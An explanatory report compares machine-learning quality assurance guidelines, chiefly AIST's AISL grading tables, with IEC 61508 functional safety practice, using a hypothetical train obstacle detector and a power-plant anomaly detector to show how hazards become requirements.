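# Quality assurance guidelines for AI in transport and power systems, and how they differ from conventional software assurance

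## What conventional safety assurance relies on, and where learned components enter

Quality assurance guidelines for artificial intelligence (AI) in transport and power systems set out what developers and operators should do, check and record before they rely on a machine-learned part in a train, an electricity grid or an industrial plant. Companies mostly adopt them voluntarily or because a contract requires it. Quality assurance means confirming, and being able to show, that a product performs as required. This definition comes from *東芝が考えるAI品質保証について* (島田, 2022), a briefing that Toshiba's chief executive gave to a committee of Japan's Digital Agency.

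Railways, utilities and plant owners already have a method for assuring safety. It was developed for conventional software, whose behaviour programmers write out as code. It fits badly with learned components, which are parts of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data. Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST) was among the first of several bodies that have tried to fill this gap, with a guideline in 2020. This section starts with the older method, because judging the substitutes requires knowing what they have to replace.

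### From hazard to test

Engineers call the older method functional safety. *Functional Safety*, a course text at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (Lundteigen, 2026), defines it as the safety achieved when active systems using electrical, electronic or programmable technology respond to hazardous situations. A typical system has a sensor, a controller, and a device that acts, such as a valve or a brake. Railway signalling also counts, because safety depends on it working continuously. The general standard is IEC 61508, which the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) first published in 1998 and last revised in 2010. Railways, process plants, nuclear power and the car industry each have their own standards alongside it.

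Until the 1980s, safety systems used electromechanical relays for their logic. When programmable controllers arrived, many engineers doubted that they belonged in a safety system. Lundteigen recounts that these engineers found software harder to understand and verify than wiring, feared that a fault could stay hidden until a rare condition triggered it, and worried that later changes would introduce new faults. The industry responded with disciplined development practices, which make up much of IEC 61508. The same concerns now come up about learned components, but those development practices rely on things that a learned component does not have.

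Conventional safety assurance starts long before anyone writes code. Engineers identify the hazardous equipment, such as a pressure vessel and its pipes, and ask what could go wrong, how often, and with what consequences. They then compare the risk with what the owner, the authorities or society will accept. The difference is the risk reduction that safety systems must provide.

Suppose the pressure climbs dangerously once a year, and the owner can accept an accident from that cause once in 200 years. The shutdown function may then fail on no more than one demand in 200:

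accidents per year = demands per year × probability of failure on demand = 1 × 0.005 = 0.005

IEC 61508 sorts such targets into four safety integrity levels (SILs), with 4 the strictest.

| SIL | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

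The middle column applies to functions that have to act no more than once a year on average, and the right-hand column to functions that act more often or run all the time. The vessel's shutdown function, at 0.005, falls in SIL 2. The upper limit of the SIL 4 band, 10⁻⁸ per hour, is one dangerous failure in about 11,400 years of running. Many railway signalling functions carry SIL 4, but some other industries exclude it because they think it unrealistic to build and operate a function at that level.

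The specification comes next. It is a written statement of what the system must do, precise enough that a reader can tell whether a given behaviour satisfies it. For each safety function, it lists the safe state, the response time, the expected sources of demand and the highest tolerable rate of false trips, among other things. In one of Lundteigen's teaching examples, the software must trip a reactor within 500 milliseconds when two of three pressure sensors detect high pressure.

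A design document then records how the software will meet the specification. In the same example, a safety input module receives the pressure readings, one named controller runs the shutdown logic, and an output module commands the valve. A more detailed layer of the design assigns the pressure transmitter to node 3, rack 1, input card 2, channel 5. A reviewer who has never met the designers can trace the high-pressure requirement to a terminal on a card and object to any step.

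Programmers write the code only after the specification, architecture and module design are done. Testers then check single modules against the module design, the assembled modules against the architecture, and the whole against the specification. The contents list of BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), the British edition of the standard's part on software, follows this order, from requirements through architecture, detailed design and code to module tests, integration tests and validation. Because each test is linked to a requirement, a missing test shows up as a gap in a table of requirements and tests.

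All this testing needs a test oracle, which is a means of determining whether an output is correct. For conventional software, the specification is the oracle. If it requires a trip command within 500 milliseconds of the pressure exceeding a limit, the tester can simulate a pressure above that limit and time the response, without having to judge what the right answer is.

### Failure rates for hardware, prescribed methods for software

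For the most part, nobody measures how often safety software fails, although the figures in the table suggest otherwise. Hardware wears out, and statistics on large numbers of valves or relays give a usable failure rate. Software fails because somebody made a mistake in specifying, writing or using it, not because it wears out, and the same conditions will produce the same failure every time. Omron's *What Does Software Safety Integrity Mean In The Context Of Safety Integrity* reproduces the IEC's explanation that a numerical demonstration is in general possible only for random hardware failures, and that assessors generally have to judge the measures against software faults qualitatively. "SIL 3 software" is therefore shorthand for software whose developers used techniques appropriate to a SIL 3 function.

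IEC 61508 grades those techniques by level. For instance, automated checking of error-prone parts of a programming language has no recommendation at SIL 1 and 2 but is "highly recommended" at SIL 3 and 4, where a team that leaves it out has to explain why. Manufacturers turn the grades into their own rules. The safety manual for one ABB controller forbids loops in a text-based language when the program serves a safety function, and permits a language for step-by-step sequences only up to SIL 2. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Concepts and Requirements* includes one statistical technique, probabilistic testing, in the long checklist from which a developer may choose.

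Conventional assurance therefore already assumes that people who follow a prescribed process will leave few enough mistakes behind. Decades of use support this assumption, but no calculation derives a failure rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour from the checklist. AI guidelines also consist largely of graded activities and records. It would be unfair to fault them for using process in place of measurement, since IEC 61508 does the same. They should be judged on whether their activities catch the mistakes that matter in a learned component.

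### What training puts in place of code

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters. Developers choose the function's structure, then run a training algorithm that adjusts the parameters until the outputs on example data are close to the desired ones. Usually each example has a label, which is the answer a person or an instrument has assigned to it, such as "person on the track" or "empty track" for a photograph. Developers hold back some labelled examples as a test set and use them to estimate how often the finished model is right. In *Open Problems in Engineering and Quality Assurance of Safety Critical Machine Learning*, Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae (2018), three engineers at the car-parts maker DENSO, point out that if developers split one dataset at random, the training and test sets will resemble each other, but how either relates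 to the conditions the system will meet in service remains unknown.

Some models are trained without labels. 島田 described a monitoring service for settling tanks at water-treatment plants that uses models trained with and without labels. One model is trained only on data from normal operation and flags departures from it. Another is trained on labelled examples of trouble as well, and distinguishes six kinds of abnormal state.

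No one in this process writes down, case by case, what the component should do. *機械学習品質マネジメントの体系化に向けて* (小西, 大岩 and 妹尾, 2022), by three AIST researchers, describes the advantage of machine learning as the ability to build, from large amounts of data, software too complex for people to specify in full. It adds that some parts of the product then have no specification to test against, so the conventional method cannot assure them.

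Lundteigen reads the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 as not permitting AI at all, because the standard expects safety software to have properties that are hard to show for a trained model, such as a correct specification, simplicity and predictable behaviour. The third edition will probably be less strict. A draft that BSI circulated in 2025 sorts software into technology classes. The standard would apply directly to class I, and to class II only together with extra requirements from ISO/IEC TS 22440, a companion document on AI. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page gives early 2027 as the likely date for the new edition, and the 2010 edition remains in force until then.

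### Uses in transport and power

In power line inspection, drones photograph the lines and a model marks spots for a maintenance crew to look at, though the crew still decides what to check. 島田 examined this case in 2022 and warned that recognition may get much worse as the surroundings change, and that the model may mark so many spots that inspection costs more than before. Anomaly detection is similar but uses sensor readings instead of photographs. Grid operators also use learned models to forecast demand and wind and solar output, and they use these forecasts to decide which power stations should run. Other models advise control-room staff, for example by proposing a switching action or a timetable change.

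Obstacle detection is closer to the controls. In automated cars, which Kuwajima and colleagues analyse, learned models can recognise what is around the vehicle and help plan its path, while conventional control methods can handle steering and braking. A train needs less path planning because it can't steer, but it must detect obstacles much further ahead because it takes so long to stop.

Whether such a component can do harm directly depends on what happens between its output and any physical effect. If an obstacle detector controls the brakes, a missed obstacle can immediately lead to a collision, and a false detection triggers an emergency stop, which may throw standing passengers to the floor. A missed crack in an insulator does no immediate harm, but it remains until another inspection finds it or the part fails. A bad forecast affects the grid through the decisions of an operator, who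 normally holds some generation in reserve.

Components that affect safety only indirectly can still cause harm. A plant owner who trusts an anomaly detector may lengthen the interval between manual inspections, and staff who have seen it work for years may stop checking for faults themselves. If the detector then misses a fault, the other checks that might catch it are much weaker than when the detector was installed.

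Equipment in these industries stays in service for a long time, which makes the problem harder than it would be in, say, a phone app. Lundteigen puts the operating phase of a safety system at 10 to 30 years, sometimes more. Throughout that time, a fixed model will treat a given photograph the same way, just as conventional code does a given pressure reading, but the photographs will change as trees grow, operators replace cameras, and new rolling stock appears on the next track. Kuwajima and colleagues warn that the gap between the data developers tested on and the data a model receives in operation widens over time.

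The other feature is availability. Passengers and electricity customers expect service nearly all the time, so an operator cannot halt a line or a generating unit whenever a model needs attention. False alarms disrupt service, which is why conventional specifications already cap the rate of false trips. They also reduce safety, because people learn to ignore or switch off a device that keeps stopping them unnecessarily.

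### Two illustrative examples

The rest of this report uses two examples for comparison. One is a hypothetical obstacle detector on a suburban train. A camera behind the windscreen sends ten images a second to a model trained on labelled images of track with and without people, vehicles and fallen objects. When the model detects an obstacle on the track ahead, the train brakes without waiting for the driver. In an 18-hour day, the camera produces 648,000 images. If the model wrongly detected an obstacle in just one image in a million, and each error stopped the train, each train would make about two unnecessary emergency stops every three days. A real design would wait for several images to agree before braking, so the train would travel somewhat further before stopping.

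The other is an anomaly detector in a power plant, a simplified version of one that Toshiba had on trial in 2022 at the Mikawa power station in Omuta, southern Japan. It is meant to spot trouble earlier than a person would by looking for small departures from the normal pattern in readings from hundreds or thousands of sensors. It can only raise an alert, and maintenance staff decide whether the plant needs work. In the simplified version, a conventional system entirely separate from the detector still shuts down the unit at fixed limits.

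The detector's weak point is its definition of "normal", which developers base on data from one period. When the plant's ordinary readings later shift, the detector gets worse even though nobody has changed it. In the trial 島田 described, the detector also monitors its own performance for this decline, and staff confirm the finding before they order a new model.

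## How guidelines turn a hazard into requirements on a learned component

The SIL of conventional software determines its list of development techniques. A learned component needs a similar method for turning a hazard into a list of things its developers must do. The third English edition of AIST's *Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline* (2023) provides one, and a railway engineer would recognise most of the steps.

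A committee of AIST staff, academics and company engineers wrote AIST's *Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline* with money from NEDO, a Japanese government agency that funds industrial research. The guideline has no legal force, and even its "normative" provisions apply only to organisations that choose to adopt it. The current edition is the fourth, published in Japanese in December 2023 according to the guideline's web page, with an English version still to come. It keeps the third edition's grading tables but lengthens the list of things developers have to check.

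Both editions are mainly about models trained on labelled examples, which suits the obstacle detector. The anomaly detector instead learns what is normal from unlabelled readings. The fourth edition lets developers apply its approach to such models if they can label at least some test data, which a power plant might do from its records of past faults. It excludes problems where the developers cannot say what the right answer is, such as a game-playing program stronger than the people who built it.

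### Three layers of quality

AIST distinguishes three kinds of quality. Quality in use is what users get from the whole system. External quality is what the system requires of the learned component, and internal quality is what developers can check in the component's data, model and operation.

For the suburban train, quality in use includes not hitting anything on the track in the conditions it runs in. This requires an external quality of the model, the ability to recognise people, vehicles and fallen objects in all expected weather and light. That ability depends on internal qualities, such as having enough training images from each of those conditions. AIST works through nearly the same example with a self-driving car.

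The guideline does not prescribe quality in use, because it varies so much between applications. For external quality, developers set a target level and try to reach it by improving the internal qualities. They do not measure external quality directly, because AIST assumes no single number captures it well enough. An AI safety level (AISL), like a SIL for software, therefore describes how much the developers had to do, not a measured failure rate.

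The external qualities are safety (which AIST also calls risk avoidance), performance, fairness, privacy and security, which protects the other four from attackers. Safety has seven levels, and performance, fairness and privacy have three each. Security has no levels, so developers carry out a risk assessment instead.

These qualities can conflict. For example, a model trained on many dangerous situations may become less accurate in ordinary ones. The fourth edition normally puts society's demands, such as safety, ahead of commercial ones, and accepts weaker performance if the product still meets the business need. Fairness matters little in equipment inspection. If a model detects one type of damage more reliably than another, nobody should lower the better detection rate to make the two equal.

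The third edition lists nine internal qualities:

| Code | Internal quality | What developers have to show |
|---|---|---|
| A-1 | Sufficiency of problem domain analysis | They have identified the situations the component will meet |
| A-2 | Sufficiency of data design | They have chosen which combinations of situations the data must include |
| B-1 | Coverage of datasets | Each chosen combination has enough data, without gaps |
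| B-2 | Uniformity of datasets | Situations occur in the data about as often as in service, or the developers have weighed the reasons for a different mix |
| B-3 | Adequacy of data | Individual records and labels are correct, genuine and recent enough |
| C-1 | Correctness of trained models | The model gives the expected outputs on the datasets |
| C-2 | Stability of trained models | The model also behaves as expected on inputs outside the datasets |
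| D-1 | Reliability of underlying software systems | The programs that train and run the model work correctly |
| E-1 | Maintainability of qualities in operation | The other qualities last while the system is in service |

Conventional software testing deals with D-1. The other eight either have no close equivalent in the IEC 61508 checklists or replace work that programmers used to do while writing the code.

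The fourth edition extends the list to fourteen items. It adds an analysis of the problem's background (A-0) before A-1 and makes continuous monitoring and record-keeping in service (E-0) a separate item. The other three additions, B-4, C-3 and D-2, collect requirements that matter for only one external quality, such as privacy. For safety, A-0 refers developers to established methods of finding hazards, including those in IEC 61508 and the car industry's ISO 26262, so a railway that already does this analysis well has little to add.

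Conventional assurance also relies on a design that a reviewer can follow, but AIST does not ask for this in a trained model. It treats explaining the model's behaviour as one possible way to support the other qualities, and in 2023 it considered the techniques too immature to require. It also doubts that explanation would be enough to establish reliability, since engineers can analyse a conventional program completely and still find it unreliable in a complicated environment. Without a design review, assurance has to rely much more on the data and the tests.

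### From the harm to a level

Before anyone assigns a level, developers following the fourth edition decide whether the system needs a safety function of roughly SIL 1 or above. If it does, they first apply IEC 61508 or their industry's own standard. They then list the ways the system could fail and the resulting harm, sketch the design, and work out which functions the learned component will perform. Only this last step is specific to machine learning.

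AISL 1 to 4 correspond roughly to the four SILs. AIST added three lower levels, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, because many uses of machine learning risk only small losses, which conventional safety standards put in a single class, "not applicable". The decimals keep the levels in order without changing which AISL corresponds to which SIL.

Two questions determine the level: how bad is the expected harm, and can a person prevent it? This is the table for harm to people, with the wording shortened:

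| Expected harm | Nobody can prevent it | A person monitoring can prevent it | A person always checks or operates manually |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several deaths at once | Use SIL | Use SIL | Use SIL |
| Death or injury of one person | Use SIL | Use SIL | Use SIL |
| Lasting disability | Use SIL | 2 | 1 |
| Serious injury | Use SIL | 1 | 0.2 |
| Minor injury | 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Minor injury that the victim can easily avoid | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
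| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |

"Use SIL" means the team follows the functional safety standard to find the learned component's SIL, then gives the component the AISL with the same number. The second row overlaps with the rows for milder injuries below it, so it is probably meant for fatal accidents.

A separate table covers financial harm:

| Expected loss | Nobody can prevent it | A person monitoring can prevent it | A person always checks or operates manually |
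|---|---|---|---|
| Threatens the company's survival | (4) | (3) | 2 |
| Seriously disrupts the business | (3) | 2 | 1 |
| Considerable, specific loss | 2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Slight loss of profit | 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| None | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

In most rows, each step to the right lowers the level by one grade. Where people could die, human oversight does not automatically lower the level, and the team has to justify any reduction based on it within the functional safety analysis.

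The brackets mark levels that AIST does not expect anyone to assign to a learned component. If the analysis gives AISL 3 or 4, whether through this table or through a SIL, the team should redesign the system so that it depends less on the component.

Conventional software can also lower the component's level. If a separate program monitors the model's outputs and overrides the bad ones, the fourth edition sets the component's level one grade below that of the whole system, provided that conventional methods can show the monitoring program is good enough. This rule does not apply where a functional safety standard already determines the component's level. If the component has no influence on a quality, its level for that quality is 0.

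### The two examples graded

AIST grades neither the obstacle detector nor the anomaly detector, but its tables are simple enough to apply:

| Error | Harm assumed | Who can prevent it | AISL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle detector misses a person on the track | Death | Makes no difference in this row | Same number as the SIL |
| Obstacle detector stops the train for nothing | Minor injury | Nobody | 1 |
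| The same false detection, if the detector only warns the driver | Minor injury | The driver, who checks each warning | 0.1 |
| Anomaly detector raises a false alert | Considerable loss | Staff, who check each alert | 0.2 |
| Anomaly detector misses a fault | Considerable loss | Staff on their usual rounds | 1 |
| The same missed fault, after the plant has ended the rounds | Considerable loss | Nobody | 2 |

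A component has to meet the strictest level required for any of its errors, so the error of missing a person determines the obstacle detector's level. If the railway's own analysis assigns the detector SIL 2, it gets AISL 2, but if the analysis assigns SIL 4, the railway has to go back to the system design. A driver who watches the track and can brake leaves less risk for the detector to remove, which may justify a lower SIL. On a driverless train, the detector would have to provide the whole risk reduction.

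Unnecessary stops show the effect of oversight more clearly. The train brakes by itself, so nobody can prevent the jolt, and the potential injury, a bruised passenger, leads to a rating of AISL 1. If the detector only warned the driver, who then checked the track before braking, the same false detection would rank two grades lower. But the driver's reaction time would delay braking whenever the obstacle was real.

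The anomaly detector gets level 0 for injuries, since a separate conventional system shuts the unit down without it. For financial harm, the right-hand column suits only false alerts, because maintenance staff can check an alert before deciding what to do. A missed fault produces no alert, so the plant depends on staff noticing the trouble some other way. While they continue their usual rounds, the middle column is the fair choice, which gives AISL 1. If the owner later ends the rounds, the level rises to 2, even though the model is the same. And if a breakdown could seriously disrupt the business, the level rises to 3, which AIST would not accept.

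AIST expects some operators to change the amount of supervision over time, and asks them to raise the quality target when they reduce supervision. One of its diagrams shows a staffed trial at a low quality level, then a formal gate, then unstaffed operation at a high level, with lessons from the trial used in the later stage. A railway could move from driver-supervised to driverless operation this way, but if a power plant drops its manual rounds gradually, its operators may never notice that they have passed the point where the gate should apply.

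A more basic weakness of the tables is that they record whether a person can step in, but not how reliably that person does so. They therefore give the same reduction for a driver who gets one warning a week as for a control-room operator who gets fifty an hour.

### What each level demands

The AISL then determines how thoroughly developers must work on each internal quality. The fourth edition uses this conversion for the qualities that concern analysis and data:

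| AISL | Problem analysis, data design, coverage and adequacy (A-1, A-2, B-1, B-3) | Uniformity (B-2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Level 1 | Level S1 |
| 0.2 | Level 2 | Level S2 |
| 1 | Level 3 | Level S2 |
| 2 to 4 | Level 3, plus additions that AIST has yet to decide | Level S2, plus additions that AIST has yet to decide |

Problem analysis, for example, becomes more thorough at each level. At level 1, developers record the main causes of poor quality and design the data with these in mind. Level 2 calls for a systematic analysis of risks across the whole system, with written reasons for the choices. At level 3, developers also search earlier studies of similar systems and use engineering methods such as fault tree analysis, which works backwards from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it.

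Performance can also raise the requirement. If a contract makes a certain detection rate a condition of acceptance, the component normally has the top performance level, which requires at least level 2 in problem analysis even if the component's safety level is only 0.1.

The anomaly detector at AISL 1 gets a complete list of requirements for its analysis and data, while the obstacle detector at AISL 2 gets the same list, with further requirements promised but not specified. The guideline therefore stops giving complete requirements at about the point where the risks in transport and power become serious. At AISL 3 and 4 this is deliberate, because AIST does not want learned components there. The gap at AISL 2 is harder to defend. The tables allow a component to have that level, for instance where an error could disable someone for life but a person monitoring could prevent it, yet developers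 can't find out what is required beyond level 3. They have to settle that themselves with their assessor or customer.

### Buyers, suppliers and second-hand models

Railways and utilities often buy a learned component from another company. A buyer can write the guideline into the contract as a specification, and the supplier can use it to estimate the hours and the price. The fourth edition gives a sample division of work in which the buyer describes the requirements and provides a list of known risks from a similar product. The supplier analyses the risks and proposes quality levels, and the buyer reviews these, provides the data and checks the test report.

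AIST warns buyers about a common arrangement in which the supplier only has to reach an agreed accuracy on the buyer's data, and the buyer is responsible for whether those data suit the purpose. For example, a railway that supplies only summer video and asks for 99% accuracy on it may receive a detector that meets the target but was developed without any images of snow.

Buyer and supplier may also be unable to state a sensible target before anyone has tried to train a model. AIST therefore lets developers experiment freely in a trial phase, which it counts as part of finding out the requirements. They then write the requirements down properly and begin formal development, where they train and test repeatedly against them. If the specification has to change after that, AIST counts the work so far as part of the trial. This is realistic about how people build models, and it keeps the conventional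 order of specification before final test. A team might, however, set the target at whatever the trial model happened to achieve. An independent hazard analysis protects against this because it fixes the required safety before anyone sees the results.

Reuse raises similar problems. Suppose a railway wants to adopt another line's obstacle detector. It can examine the original training data and repeat the whole quality process for its own line, or it can rely on the earlier records, but only if the previous owner worked to at least the same level and the new operating conditions fall entirely within the old ones. A line with heavy snow could not rely on the records for a detector from a line without snow. For less demanding uses, the fourth edition allows developers to treat the old data as unknown and concentrate on testing, though it says spot checks on a finished model are probably not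 enough by themselves.

### QA4AI, Toshiba and the newer AIST guidelines

QA4AI, a Japanese consortium of researchers and engineers, has its own guideline with five axes: data integrity, model robustness, system quality, process agility and customer expectation. The axes for data and models largely overlap with AIST's groups B and C. Process agility is how quickly a team can improve the product and correct its faults. Customer expectation, which has no counterpart among AIST's internal qualities, covers how much the customer expects of the product and whether the customer accepts that a learned component will sometimes be wrong.

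The axes help a quality assurance team find its weak spots, such as high expectations combined with poor data. But they don't turn a particular hazard into graded requirements, so a railway would still need IEC 61508 or AIST's tables for that.

Toshiba has turned this kind of general advice into a company guideline with checklists for its own engineers. It also gives customers a quality card for the AI they buy. AIST's guideline is written mostly for the companies that provide and build a system, and a plant owner with no machine-learning staff would struggle to read the records kept under it. A card is far easier to use, although the customer then relies on the supplier's summary.

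This process is harder to apply when the component is a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that other companies adapt to their own needs. The supplier of an ordinary component can agree in its contract with the buyer to share the work, but a foundation model's developer usually has no such contract with the adapting company. The fourth edition therefore leaves the adapting company to study whatever quality information the developer provides and close any gap itself. In 2023 AIST also considered the evaluation of generated text and images an unsolved problem.

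The institute has since issued separate guidelines for generative AI (May 2025) and multimodal models (May 2026). Multimodal models handle several kinds of data together, such as photographs and text, and the 2026 guideline includes a case on ageing infrastructure. A multimodal inspection model might write a paragraph about a bridge's condition from a photograph, and that paragraph is much harder to mark as right or wrong than a label reading "crack" or "no crack".

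## Requirements when the task cannot be fully specified

A safety level determines how much work developers must do, but they still have to know what the component should output for a given photograph. With conventional software, they look this up in the specification. To specify the obstacle detector this way, someone would have to write a rule that separates every image of a blocked track from every image of a clear one.

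### Why "detect any obstacle" is not a complete rule

A rule for detecting obstacles on a railway would have to count a concrete block on the rails as an obstacle but not a plastic bag, although both may look like a pale smudge at 300 metres. It would also have to count a person between the rails but not one on the platform a metre away. To do this, it would have to define blocks, bags and people and locate each one using only the colour and brightness of the pixels.

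*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) discusses the difficulty of specifying what counts as a pedestrian. A standing figure with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head is almost certainly a pedestrian, but this rule leaves out someone in a wheelchair or half hidden behind a parked car. An object eight feet tall or more is almost certainly not a pedestrian, but neither are many shorter objects. Such rules can classify only some images. They also depend on other terms that need defining, such as "leg", which nobody can fully define in pixels either. Salay and Czarnecki call this the grounding problem.

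They consider obstacle detection easier to specify than pedestrian detection. In their view, developers could specify and program the detection of any obstacle within 10 metres, because radar or lidar, which measures distance with laser light, can establish that something is there. They recommend that developers first check whether ordinary code can meet a safety requirement, and use it if it can. Developers can sometimes make this possible by choosing a stricter requirement, such as stopping for every object, not just pedestrians.

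Stopping for every object could work for a train moving slowly through a depot. At line speed, the train has to react to things several hundred metres away, and it would stop for bags, birds and drifting snow. To avoid those stops, the detector has to distinguish between kinds of object, which are again hard to define.

Salay and Czarnecki reviewed the verification and testing methods in ISO 26262, weighting each by how strongly the standard recommends it. They found that only about half of the methods remain usable without a specification. If there is a specification but nobody can interpret how the model works, nearly all the testing methods remain usable, but only about a quarter of the verification methods do. Image-recognition models usually lack a specification and are also uninterpretable.

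### What an accuracy target leaves open

When a task cannot be fully specified, a contract may instead require a level of accuracy, such as 99%. Suppose a test set has 10,000 images, of which 100 show people on the track on rainy nights. A detector that misses all 100 and gets everything else right scores 99%. So does one whose 100 errors are all false alarms on images of empty track. Both meet the target because it limits how many errors a detector makes, but not which ones.

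Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae (2019), in *Engineering problems in machine learning systems*, propose separate targets for each condition. Their illustration for a car looks like this:

| Condition | Share of the data | Pedestrians recognised | Vehicles recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine day | 40% | 90% | 80% |
| Fine night | 30% | 85% | 85% |
| Rainy day | 20% | 90% | 80% |
| Rainy night | 10% | 85% | 85% |

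If pedestrians appear in the same proportions as in the data, these targets average 88% for pedestrians. A model that recognised every pedestrian by day but only 70% at night would also average 88%, but it would fail both night-time targets. The table doesn't specify which 15% of pedestrians the model may miss at night, so they could all be people in dark coats.

### Test data as the specification

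The table is part of a broader proposal by Kuwajima and colleagues, who treat the test data as the requirements specification and the training data as a large, indirect part of the design specification. The customer and developer first agree on which conditions the test data must represent, in what proportions, and how well the model must perform in each. The developer then chooses training data to meet those requirements, much as a programmer designs code to meet a specification.

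Teams tend to split whatever images they have, and the test set becomes the requirement by default. Agreeing first on the conditions the images must cover gives a railway something to review before anyone trains a model. *Automotive Perception Software Development* (2023), an interview study of car-industry developers, also treats a written data specification as a precondition for selecting data.

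A test set is only partly like a specification. A requirement to trip above a certain pressure covers every reading above it, including readings nobody has tried, whereas a test set covers only the images in it. Programmers can also read their specification as often as they like, but a model that trains on its test images may memorise them. The supplier can therefore work from a description of the test set but must keep the images out of training.

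Kuwajima and colleagues also acknowledge that ordinary test data do not show whether noise too slight for a person to see would change the model's answer, so they add separate checks for such properties. They note that there is no established way to describe the expected environment and show that the test data cover it completely. One catalogue they discuss lists 1,469 risks for computer vision, and the possible combinations soon become too many to test. Training data correspond even more loosely to a design document, since a reviewer can't trace a particular behaviour back to particular images.

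### Listing the situations

AIST's first internal quality, problem domain analysis, is a method for deciding what the data should represent. Developers list the ways in which situations differ, called attributes, and the values each attribute can take. Under the third edition, they normally include differences that change the correct answer, objects the system must handle explicitly, and conditions that make errors more likely, such as backlight. They can usually rely on training to cover differences that people can't put into words, such as AIST's example of the many ways of writing the figure 8, provided they can collect enough varied samples.

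For the obstacle detector, a first list might be:

| Attribute | Values |
|---|---|
| Object on the track | None, person, vehicle, fallen object |
| Light | Daylight, low sun ahead, night, tunnel |
| Weather | Clear, rain, snow, fog |
| Place | Straight line, curve, level crossing, station |

These values give 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 combinations. The next step is to exclude the impossible ones. If the line's tunnels have no rain, snow or fog inside them, 48 combinations are impossible. If they also have no level crossings, another four are impossible, which leaves 204. Combinations with vehicles in tunnels have to stay, because maintenance vehicles work there.

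AIST similarly distinguishes snow in a Tokyo summer, which developers may exclude, from snow in a Tokyo spring, which is rare but may still be something the system has to handle. Developers need this distinction to judge whether a gap matters when a combination later turns out to have no images.

Developers then trace the risks with a fault tree. For the train, the tree starts with a collision with a person, which could happen because the brakes fail, the person appears too close for the train to stop, or the detector misses the person. The detector might miss someone because a curve hides them, the image is poor, or the model fails on a good image.

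Following these branches reveals gaps in the first list. The list excluded rain in tunnels, but the windscreen can still be wet after the train enters one, which affects the image. A person might also be lying down. The railway could add an attribute for the windscreen (clean, wet or dirty) and divide "person" into upright and lying. The list then has five kinds of object, each with 51 possible settings and three states of the windscreen, or 765 combinations. The person hidden by a bend requires a different remedy, perhaps a lower speed limit, because training cannot bring them into the camera's view.

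AIST recommends identifying risks by brainstorming with users and learning from surprises in the trial phase, with a NASA list of 26 generic hazards as a starting point. It accepts that the completeness of the result cannot readily be measured, and relies on experts to inspect it.

### How much to analyse

AIST acknowledges that developers who could analyse every situation down to its smallest differences could write ordinary code and would gain nothing from machine learning. But it also notes that developers who overlook a situation have few chances to discover the mistake while collecting data, training and testing, so the fault may first appear in final trials or in service.

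The first half of the dilemma is less serious than it sounds, because a railway can analyse the conditions in great detail and still need a learned component. The 765 combinations describe where and when the train might meet a person, but not how to recognise one. The effort of finding suitable images for every combination limits how detailed the analysis can be, which is a problem of data design.

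Omitting a situation from the list is dangerous because the same list guides both training and testing. If nobody thinks of a flooded track that reflects the sky, the model may never learn about it, and the test set won't expose the omission.

### Restricting the operational domain

One response is to limit the situations the component has to handle. Czarnecki's *Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* describes a car's operational domain by time of day, road type, geographic area, traffic and weather. In 2018, Kuwajima and colleagues compared this domain to the scope of a warranty, because quality assurance needs a limit on what it guarantees.

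Railways have an advantage here because a suburban train runs on a known line, all of which the operator can film in advance. The operator can also exclude difficult weather, and leaving out snow and fog reduces the 765 combinations to 405.

But the railway then needs another way to run trains in fog, such as using a driver or a lower speed, and a reliable way to detect the fog. Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues (2023), in *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems*, found that people who develop driving systems have trouble detecting that a vehicle has left its operational domain. A visibility sensor beside the track might work for fog, but no single sensor can detect every condition that the developers forgot to list.

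### Specifying part of the behaviour

Salay and Czarnecki also propose partial specifications, which are rules that every output must obey even though they don't determine every output. One form has a precondition and a postcondition:

for every input I: if I satisfies the precondition, then the output F(I) must satisfy the postcondition

Another form is an invariant, a requirement that a given change to the input should not change the output. For a system F, an input I and a change g, this means F(g(I)) = F(I). For example, adding light rain to a photograph of a person on the track should not make the detector report a clear track.

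Developers have to choose invariants that suit the task. A pedestrian recogniser should still find a pedestrian who has moved to another part of the image, but the train's detector should not always report a person who has moved, because someone who goes from the track to the platform is no longer an obstacle. Developers also have to decide how large a change the component must tolerate. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) describes earlier work that used human vision to set this limit, so that a change to the image that doesn't impair a person's performance shouldn't impair the model's.

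Partial specifications can guide training and the choice of data, and engineers can check the finished model against them. A conventional program can also check the model's outputs against them during operation. For example, if the detector estimates distance and places a stationary object 50 metres further away than it did a tenth of a second earlier, the program can flag the error without knowing what the object is.

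But these rules can be very weak on their own. For example, a detector that reports a clear track for every image satisfies the rain invariant. Salay and Czarnecki therefore require developers to write the strongest partial specification they can and combine it with requirements on the data.

*RBT4DNN* (Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues, 2025) turns partial specifications into tests. Its requirements are written in ordinary language, with an "if" part and a "shall" part. For example, if there is a vehicle within 10 metres ahead in the same lane, the component shall not accelerate. This requirement is deliberately weaker than the Virginia law against following too closely, on which it is based. It uses a shorter distance than the law implies and does not demand braking, so a component that breaks the requirement also breaks the law.

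The team labelled training images with the terms in the requirements, adapted an image generator to these labelled images, and used it to produce new images that matched the "if" part of a requirement. They then checked whether the component's output satisfied the "shall" part. Across 23 requirements and four datasets, covering handwritten digits, faces, everyday objects and driving, they report that the test images were realistic and varied, and revealed faults.

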